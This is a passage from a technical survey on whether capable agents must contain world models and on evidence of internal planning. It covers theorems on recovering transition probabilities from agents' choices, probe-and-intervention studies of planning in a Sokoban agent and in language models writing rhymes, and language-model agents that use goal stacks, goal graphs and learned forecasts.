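For smaller values of *k*, the best robot also moves to the hall. It switches at *k* = 9, from which the observer can infer that the median number of successes is nine out of ten, so the lock opens about 90% of the time. If the lock opened only half the time, the robot would switch at *k* = 5. The observer needs to see only the robot's first actions, before the robot touches the lock.

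An imperfect robot may switch at a different point. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that has at least half the chance of the better one. It may choose wrongly at *k* = 9, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651, but it must choose correctly at *k* = 8, because 0.264 is less than half of 0.736. The observer therefore sees the switch at nine or ten and estimates the probability as 0.9 or 1. With more attempts, the uncertain range becomes a smaller fraction of the total number of attempts.

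These goals are hard for the kind of agent Brooks had in mind because the robot must commit before it can observe any attempts. A robot that could practise on the lock first could start without knowing the probability, but would have to learn it by practising.

### How accurate the model has to be

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates the proof so that the depth is easy to count. Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for making the attempt and one for its outcome, and the first action takes one more. A depth of 101 therefore allows 50 attempts.

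For an agent that is perfect up to this depth (δ = 0), the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 0.071. The table compares this bound with those for rarer transitions.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% |

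For an event with a probability of 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero is within the bound. If the robot drops the key on one attempt in a hundred, it has a 61% chance of never dropping it in 50 attempts. When an observer asks about drops in the same way as about the lock, the robot makes the same choices as it would if drops were impossible. This holds for any event with a probability below about 1.4%. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that is imperfect, or competent only up to some finite depth, may not have to learn its environment's rare transitions, which can matter a great deal if a rare event is harmful.

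Greater depth improves the guarantee, but slowly. To reduce the possible error for a 1% event to 0.001, the agent would have to be perfect at goals nearly 20,000 subgoals deep. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.99 need only achieve a hundredth of the best possible chance of success, which multiplies the bound by ten. If it kept the same δ up to a depth of 10,001, the bound for a probability of 0.5 would be back at 0.071.

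For nearly perfect agents, the bound is often too loose, and better questions can tighten it. Cifuentes compares a run of successes with a run of failures. If the lock opens with probability 0.9, the best robot would rather aim for 21 successes in a row (probability 0.109) than for one failure (0.1), but it would rather aim for one failure than for 22 successes in a row (0.098). These two choices alone show that the lock's probability of opening is between 0.897 and 0.901.

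Cifuentes's method also requires less of the agent, because each of its goals offers only two fixed sequences of outcomes. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" covers every possible order of those successes and failures.

### Agents with simpler goals

An agent whose goals concern only the next state may need to know much less. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability. To open the door at the next step, the robot needs to know only that turning the key is more likely to work than any other action, so it would turn the key whether the chance of success was 0.9 or 0.2.

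An optimal policy contains information about the environment because it specifies the best action in each state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the amount, in bits, at the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, for any single reward function that doesn't value every state equally. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A complete model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the choices of an agent that is perfect at one task can leave most of the model undetermined.

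### Agents that fail at some goals

Real agents rarely have a uniform failure rate. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the same rate as the theorem's error bound.

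Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that such failures are unavoidable. They prove that for any imperfect agent of a certain kind and any failure rate δ below 1, the agent will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can accumulate over a long sequence. An agent that achieves each subgoal 99% as often as the best agent would achieve 100 of them in a row only 37% as often, and 500 in a row less than 1% as often. The original theorem arrives at an arbitrarily accurate model by keeping the failure rate fixed while the depth grows without limit. If they are right, no imperfect agent of this kind can meet that condition.

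The objection is weaker than it appears. The proof behind it covers only agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, without memory. Such agents can't track which subgoals they have completed, and that alone could make them fail at long sequences. Also, Richens and colleagues' proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals for each transition, not at every goal.

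*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the uniform failure rate with an average over those either-or goals. If the agent does well on average, the recovered model is accurate on average. The bound on the average error has two main parts, one that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and one that is proportional to the average failure rate. With one choice of the constants in the proof, an average failure rate of 2% adds 0.03 to the bound, however many attempts the goals involve. An agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about a few transitions, and we can't tell from the average which ones.

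Lu and colleagues address this by checking transitions one at a time. They ask the agent either-or questions about a transition and certify it if the answers are consistent with the true probability. At *n* = 100, their bound on the error for certified transitions is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem.

They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment could test the certification but not whether model-free agents acquire models.

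Certification also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. Certification is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but not for learning from the agent about an environment nobody understands.

A partial model may even be preferable to a full one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out intentions expressed in language must have predictive models of the states and actions relevant to those intentions. On tabletop robot tasks, search with partial models considered fewer alternatives and earned higher rewards than search with full models.

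### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem also requires the agent to respond the same way every time and to see the complete state. Cifuentes removes both conditions, with some tradeoffs.

An agent that tosses a coin at every either-or question achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about what it knows. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The bound also gets worse, rising from 0.071 to about 0.11 for a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101, even with δ = 0.

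The extension to hidden states is narrower than it sounds. After its first action, the robot can move at random, even without working sensors, because it will eventually make enough attempts at the lock. To choose the better alternative, it would still have to know how often the lock opens, but it wouldn't have to know where it was or even that it had achieved its goal.

This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, the robot could act optimally without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes adds that the result may also fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly.

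Nayebi instead has the agent bet on whether it will observe an event, then carry out a prescribed sequence of actions. An agent with a low average failure rate must usually bet correctly when one outcome is clearly more likely. But we can't infer the probabilities from its bets, because it should bet that an event will happen whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same correct choice in every such bet but different probabilities.

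An observer can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% lottery treats the event's probability as between 70% and 80%. If the agent makes no mistakes, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 with ten evenly spaced lotteries, but can be as high as 0.5 with a single lottery at 50%. When the agent can see the whole state, the observer can use repeated attempts instead of lotteries and vary the number of successes that the agent has to beat.

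### What an agent has to remember

When the agent can't see everything, it may need to remember what has already happened. Suppose a closed door looks the same whether it is locked or unlocked. A robot that has just unlocked the door should bet that it will open, while a robot that has just locked it should bet that it won't. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, the robot will make the same bet and be wrong in one of them. Nayebi uses this argument to derive a lower bound on the failure rate of any agent whose memory doesn't distinguish between such histories.

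*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to agents that know their goal but not which version of an environment they are in. If two versions require different actions at a place the agent must pass through, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish the versions there. The theorem doesn't require this if the same action works in both.

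The test environment was a corridor ending in a fork, with one destination above and another below. In half the games, the "up" and "down" actions were swapped, and the agent could find out which version it was in only by trying one. Success rates after training, averaged over eight runs, were as follows.

| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% |
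| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told the version | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told the version | 78% |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always choosing the same action at the fork. The trained agent without memory did worse because it often hesitated there or went back down the corridor. The recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, did no better when told the version than when they had to work it out, so their remaining failures probably came from difficulties in training.

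Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was no better than chance because the agents had no evidence yet. On later visits, accuracy was at least 97% for the agents with memory and still 50% for the one without.

An agent can distinguish two versions without remembering how each works. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory if that memory is also enough to estimate the values of a suitable set of one-step goals. A second network used the memory of the recurrent agent that saw only positions to predict the next position at the fork, and was wrong 17% of the time. Always guessing the most common position was wrong 46% of the time.

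### Causes and counterfactuals

In a related 2024 theorem, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment.

Suppose that when the robot turns the key, the door unlocks and a light on the lock turns green in the same step. A model of transition probabilities predicts both, but doesn't show whether the bolt switches on the light or the circuit that powers the light also releases the bolt. As long as nothing changes, the robot can achieve its goals without knowing which. But if someone disconnects the light, the robot needs to know to predict whether the door will still open.

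Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a robot might face either of two locks, each of which opens half the time when the robot turns the key quickly and half the time when it turns the key slowly. On any given attempt, the two methods would either both work or both fail on the first lock, while exactly one would work on the second. If each attempt is independent of the last, the transition probabilities are the same for both locks, so the same policies are best for every goal. But when a quick turn has just failed, a slow turn would have failed too on the first lock and would have worked on the second. The agent's success at reaching goals therefore can't show that it knows which lock it has.

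### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The conference proceedings version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" fits the proof better than "need", although it could still suggest a separate component inside the agent.

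In an environment with 20 states and five actions, an observer would need about 100,000 either-or questions to cover all 2,000 possible transitions with 50 attempts each. An agent could answer them all from a stored table that lists only the best first action for each question. It could then move at random until it had made the required attempts, as in Cifuentes's proof. The observer could use its answers to reconstruct an accurate model of the environment, but the agent would never have predicted a state or compared two outcomes. Given a goal that wasn't in the table, it could not work out what to do.

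Filling in the table with correct answers still requires enough information about the environment to determine its transition probabilities. The theorem therefore undermines the hope that a general agent could avoid learning how its environment works, but it leaves open Brooks's claim that an agent can act intelligently without an explicit representation.

There is also a practical argument against the table. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer for each. An agent that succeeded at nearly all of them would have to compute its answers from something much smaller than a table, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the agent has limited memory and is much more broadly competent than the proof requires.

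The recovered model also describes the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly at a set of goals, there is a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, a robot that keeps walking into locked doors would do well in a building without locks. An observer therefore has to know that the agent succeeds in the real environment before treating the recovered probabilities as true. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

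They hope that people could use extracted models to check the plans of agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do, even if the agents don't use those models themselves. But their method requires querying the agent separately about each transition, and they have tested it on only 20 states.

Questioning an agent can also underestimate what it knows, because an agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail at the goals. Researchers who can examine a network's internal activity can instead find activity that seems to represent a state of the world, change it, and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Some have used this test to look for planning in model-free agents. Richens and colleagues warn that using it to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to such a change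 comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model.

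## Planning inside neural networks and language-model agents

Researchers can test whether a capable agent plans with its world model by looking for representations of future steps in its internal activity and altering them.

### A puzzle-playing agent that learned to search

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, applies this method to an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning in general.

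The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. It has no built-in world model or search procedure, and it learned to play from 250 million moves. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move. This structure suits the puzzle because the network can represent the board and revise that representation before it moves.

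Such an agent might play well by following learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, such as whether the agent will later step onto a square and from which direction, or whether it will push a box off that square and in which direction. To look for these facts, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer kept for one square, yet it predicted the agent's future moves far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to keep each part of the plan at the matching place on its internal map.

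Together, the answers for all 64 squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths change as the network computes. In some levels, the network first marks an obvious route that turns out to be impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it reassigns a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its internal plan became a better prediction of its later actions.

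To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for a suitable direction to the start of the long route. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

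| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between random patterns, but the probe patterns did much better on average in every layer. This is good evidence that the internal plan controls the moves. The plan also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

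The network seems to search in both directions, growing some paths forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. Growing a path backward resembles goal regression with a single fact, the box's position, because the box must be on a neighbouring square before it can reach the target. The evidence for this two-way search is weaker because it consists of examples of plans forming. The interventions show that the agent follows its plan, but they don't test how it forms the plan.

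Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Their method requires researchers to guess what a plan might consist of, which is much easier on a grid than in an office or on a website.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

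A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make two lines of verse rhyme, it could improvise until the end of the second line and only then look for a word that fits, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" were present at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line to suit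 the new ending.

The researchers also inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. But Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some planned words, or the model doesn't always plan.

A similar example comes from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* applies this method to a couplet, and the descriptions mention "rabbit" as the intended rhyme before the model writes it.

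Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a readout of this kind is not enough to establish planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting by twos takes no planning. They require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model both to produce that word and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. They call these two conditions forward and backward planning, but the terms do not refer to the direction of a search.

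Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word has to be "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a" on such problems, while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of cases that called for it. Features for "accountant" were active inside the models before the article. Suppressing those features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made the correct article much more likely.

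The Qwen models showed less sign of planning when they wrote couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered its features for the rhyme sound, it switched to the new sound about 40% of the time. The other words in the line also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models often identify a rhyme in advance but do little to prepare for it.

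Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activity between lines that ended in one sound and lines that ended in another, then added it to the model's activity at the end of the first line. This changed the continuation of one line about a brick house from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain".

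In a test of whether the words before the rhyme helped, each model had to fill in the last word of the second line again, this time without seeing the first line. All the models supplied the expected rhyme more often than chance, and the rates for altered lines were close to those for ordinary ones.

The two teams probably disagree because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while they checked whether the altered line helped, which could hide a small contribution from the line's words. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, so a small contribution would be easier to detect.

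Their results still don't show that the models store a plan. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line may only change the sound that the model later attends to. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared that position with the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But replacing that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout and made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break.

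In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in a text to another. These five heads copy the rhyme from the last word of a line to the line break.

Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in four smaller models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and did not find one. Inserting a rhyme word there usually made the model begin the next line with that word but left the rhyme at the end the same. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies rather than a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and the tools were different.

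Hanna and Ameisen suggest why small models plan so little. During ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text and then receives the correct word, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still receives "an" and can go on to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so planning may help it more.

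A rhyme is also a modest goal. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, and reaching it required no chain of subgoals like the one from the parcel back to the key. These models also don't seem to have one general mechanism for planning. In the model that Maar and colleagues studied most closely, the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model answered questions. The experiments show that some language models choose an ending before they write toward it, but not that a model can work out a long plan internally.

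### Asking a language model to plan backward

A language model can also write its plan out, and then anyone can check whether the plan works. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on three kinds of problem:

- Find the shortest path between two points in a network.
- Turn one list of numbers into another by operations such as reversing it or shifting it along.
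- Rearrange four coloured blocks into a required set of stacks.

For each problem, the model proposed up to six plans, checked them itself and chose one. When planning backward, it wrote the steps from last to first and then reversed them. Its success depended partly on the problem. In the network problems, each direction generally worked better when a standard search in that direction needed fewer steps. But at the same level of difficulty, planning backward was less successful than planning forward.

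Ren and colleagues suspected that the model was worse at planning backward because it writes from beginning to end and because of biases in its training data. They therefore had it flip the problem by swapping the goal and the starting state. If the problem was a network of one-way connections, the model also reversed every connection. It then planned forward in the flipped problem, reversed the order of the steps, and replaced each step with its opposite, so "put yellow on red" became "unstack yellow from red".

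The table shows success rates in four of the ten settings, each with 200 trials. For the last column, the model chose randomly between the original and flipped problem on each attempt.

| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Original and flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way network, 12 points | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| One-way network, 12 points | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
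| Lists: shift, reverse, swap | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

Flipping removed most of the disadvantage, which suggests that the difficulty came from writing a plan in reverse order rather than from starting at the goal. Mixing the two versions worked best, partly because it gave the model more varied plans to choose from.

Unlike goal regression, flipping requires every action to have an opposite and the goal to be a complete state. The original parcel errand meets neither requirement, because the robot can't lock the door again and many states satisfy the goal. Suda's dual problem avoids both difficulties.

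These figures describe GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and don't establish that current models have the same gap. Some evidence suggests that stronger models reason backward more often. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve problems by writing and running code. The stronger models more often worked backward from the required result, checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts. Strong and weak models broke problems into subgoals equally often.

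Training on examples of these habits improved two of the three models the researchers tried. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 6.3% when the model learned from worked examples and by 10.7% with reinforcement learning. Because the examples combined several habits, the results don't show how much working backward contributed. Unlike Ren and colleagues, the researchers also didn't compare success in the two directions.

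### Agents that keep a stack of goals

An agent often discovers an action's precondition only when the action fails. Many language-model agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The agent's current goal is somewhere in the accumulated text, but the agent keeps no separate record of it. After a failure, it may keep trying variations of an action that can't work yet.

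Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, add such a record. Their agent keeps its goals in a stack, with the whole task at the bottom and the goal it is working on at the top. It checks the top goal whenever that goal changes, an action fails, or the situation changes in an important way. A language model answers two questions: does this goal still contribute to the task, and is it feasible now? The program then follows fixed rules:

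- If the goal is complete, remove it and return to the one below.
- If the goal doesn't contribute to the task, abandon it, return to the one below and check that one too.
- If the goal contributes but something is missing, put the missing condition on top of the stack as a new goal.
- Otherwise, act on the goal.

After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model also has to identify the cause. If a prerequisite is missing, the program adds it to the stack. If the fault is temporary, the agent retries. If the agent has divided the task badly or can't make progress, it returns to the goal below the current one on the stack. Limits on the stack's size and on the number of additions and returns prevent the agent from looping forever.

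On the parcel errand, the agent might put "enter the storeroom" on top of "bring the parcel to the office". The door is locked, so it adds "unlock the door" and then "get the key". Once it has the key, it removes the top goal and returns to the door. This is close to the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver, but the older program looked up an action's preconditions in a formal description, while the new agent has to infer them from instructions and error messages.

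In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent has to settle the cost of a dinner through the payment app Venmo. Its first request fails because it has not logged in. The ReAct agent alternates between unauthorised requests and malformed login attempts until it runs out of steps, and passes one of the task's ten tests. The new agent identifies its goal as sound but blocked, adds "log in" to the stack, and passes all ten.

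The table compares success rates on AppWorld's harder set of tasks, which involve operating simulated apps, and in two text-based environments, one for household tasks and one for science experiments.

| Model | Method | AppWorld Challenge | ALFWorld (household) | ScienceWorld (experiments) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 8.6% | 81.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Verify-Backtrack Loop | 30.7% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
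| GPT-4o | ReAct | 30.2% | 85.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | Verify-Backtrack Loop | 31.7% | 94.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ReAct | 56.1% | 84.3% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Verify-Backtrack Loop | 60.0% | 94.8% | 71.6% |

The method beat ReAct in every comparison, though by very different amounts. On AppWorld Challenge, it more than tripled the smallest model's success rate, but GPT-4o solved only six more of the 417 tasks with it than with ReAct. The method also beat one that has the model reflect on its goal in free text without keeping a stack.

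An agent that keeps a stack of goals also needs a way to correct them, because otherwise it may spend its remaining steps on the wrong goal. With GPT-4o, removing the diagnosis of repeated failures lowered success on AppWorld Challenge to 26.6%, below plain ReAct. With Qwen3.5-9B, removing the regular checks lowered success on the household tasks to 76.1%, also below ReAct.

The extra checks also use more computation. On AppWorld Challenge, the Qwen agent processed about twice as many tokens per task as before, but fewer per solved task. On the science experiments, it processed more tokens both per task and per solved task. Because the same model makes the checks and chooses the actions, a wrong judgement can put a pointless goal on the stack or remove a necessary one. Going back to an earlier goal doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions, such as sending a payment.

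### Goal graphs from manuals

An agent can look up what a goal requires instead of waiting for an action to fail. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes *Goal-Oriented Graphs*, in which each node is a goal and each link leads to a prerequisite. To build such a graph for a test in Minecraft, a language model extracted goals from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files, along with what each goal requires and produces. A program then compared the goals by meaning to find duplicates and to link subgoals to the goals they serve.

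To make a diamond axe, for example, a player needs diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots and more sticks, and the ingots require iron ore, a furnace and fuel. When the agent receives a goal, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the language model's prompt. The model then puts the steps in order. If a step fails because an item is missing, the agent can follow the links from that item without replanning the whole task.

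The graph can serve as advice or as a strict rule. In the strict version, the program checks each action the model proposes and rejects it if a prerequisite is missing. Like a partial-order plan, the graph does not order two goals if neither depends on the other, which can be a problem when one of them is urgent. In Leung and colleagues' example, a hospital must both stabilise a patient and review the insurance before surgery, so the graph has to record that stabilising the patient comes first.

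Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is somewhat circular, because the language model that makes mistakes about the order of steps also produces the graph meant to prevent them. They recommend treating each graph as a hypothesis. A program can check that no goal requires itself and that every chain ends in actions the agent can perform, and experts can review a sample. In the Minecraft tests, errors in the graph lowered performance but did not necessarily make planning impossible.

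A goal graph is only part of a world model. It lists the prerequisites for making an axe, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the agent digs straight down.

### Asking a language model what will happen

An agent can use a language model to forecast the result of an action before taking it. The model can predict the result directly, or it can write a program that makes the predictions and revise the program when its predictions are wrong.

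*DynaWeb* (2026) describes a model that takes a text version of a web page and an action, such as a click on a button, and predicts the next page. The model is trained to describe only what changes, because most of a page usually stays the same after a click and a model trained to reproduce the whole next page would mostly be copying. It then applies that description to the current page to produce the next one. A web agent can practise on a series of these predicted pages.

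Forecasts can also make it unnecessary to run an experiment. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that reads a machine-learning program and predicts its output, including whether it would crash. A search for better programs uses these forecasts to give higher scores to candidates that are likely to run without errors. It can also skip running the chosen program if the forecast is certain enough.

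These forecasts depend on what is in the prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic environment may be too large to describe in a single prompt. A fixed summary can leave out facts that determine the result while including many that don't matter. If the summary describes the hall's carpet but not the lock on the storeroom door, even an excellent model has no basis for predicting whether the door will open.

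*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured how accurate an agent's own forecasts were. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict how environments respond, then tested it on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. In its reasoning, the model often predicted the result of a command before running it. Training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one case, the trained model predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before applying its routing rules, so it changed the list of recipients. The version without this training wrongly expected that changing the routing would be enough.

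The percentages cover only turns in which the model made an explicit prediction, so they leave out turns in which it should have made one but didn't. A correct prediction also doesn't always lead to a better action.

Outcomes are harder to forecast when other people or agents are also acting. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of a game with several players. When an agent knew what all the players would do, forecasts helped it choose. With ten candidate actions to compare, a small model trained on 320,000 transitions worked almost as well as the real game engine. The same model gave the agent almost no advantage when it didn't know the other players' moves.

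The forecasts were also too optimistic. Plans that succeeded inside the language model did worse when the researchers replayed them in the real game. As the agent compared more candidates, the predicted benefit of its choice kept growing while the actual benefit did not. The parcel robot would have the same difficulty if a colleague sometimes took the key, because it could predict the effect of its own actions perfectly and still be wrong about whether the key would be there.

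Language-model agents can use forecasts badly even when the forecasts are accurate. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test by Qian and colleagues, who gave agents a simulator that was always right. The agents often failed to consult it when it would have helped, or misused its predictions, and some did worse when they had to use it. Besides accurate forecasts, an agent needs to recognise when a forecast is worth making and how the result should change its choice.

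## Missing preconditions, effects and actions

An agent can use its world model sensibly and still fail because the model leaves something out. In the parcel errand, the robot's table of actions could be incomplete in four ways, and each would affect the plan differently.

| What the table lacks | Example | What happens to the plan | What the robot observes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A precondition | The lock works only while the building has power | The step fails | The door stays locked when the robot turns the key |
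| An effect | The door locks behind the robot | A later step fails | The door is locked when it should be open |
| An action | A colleague will open the door on request | The planner misses a solution or settles for a worse one | Nothing unexpected |
| A distinction between states | Two keys look alike, but only one fits | The planner treats both cases the same way | The same action works on some attempts and fails on others |

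The missing action is the hardest to notice. If the robot never considers asking a colleague, it makes no prediction about asking that could turn out to be wrong.

An outcome can look random when an agent's model leaves out a distinction that affects it. For example, a robot that learns from experience may record that the key works half the time. This is accurate on average, but a robot relying on it would miss the better plan of checking the number on the key before walking to the storeroom.

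Missing preconditions, effects and actions are gaps in what the model can represent. A learned model can also represent everything relevant but get the numbers wrong, which causes other problems.

### A door that locks itself

Suppose the storeroom door swings shut and locks whenever anyone passes through it, and the robot can unlock it only from the hall. The table omits this effect, so the planner produces the usual eight-step plan, which is valid according to the table. The first four steps go as predicted until the door closes behind the robot. The robot can still pick up the parcel, but it can't leave the storeroom.

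To correct the table, someone adds an effect to both moves through the door: they delete "door open". The planner again works backward from the goal. Leaving the storeroom is still allowed, because nothing after that step needs the door to be open. After regressing through the last four steps, the planner reaches this subgoal:

*t* = {robot in storeroom, door open, parcel in storeroom}

In the old plan, the step before this was to enter from the hall. But the regression rule excludes any action that deletes a fact in the subgoal, and now

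*del* ∩ *t* = {door open}

The planner therefore rejects the step. Unlocking the door would achieve "door open", but the robot must be in the hall to do that, and the subgoal requires it to be in the storeroom. No other action helps, so the planner finds no plan. This is correct because, with these actions, a robot that enters the storeroom can't leave.

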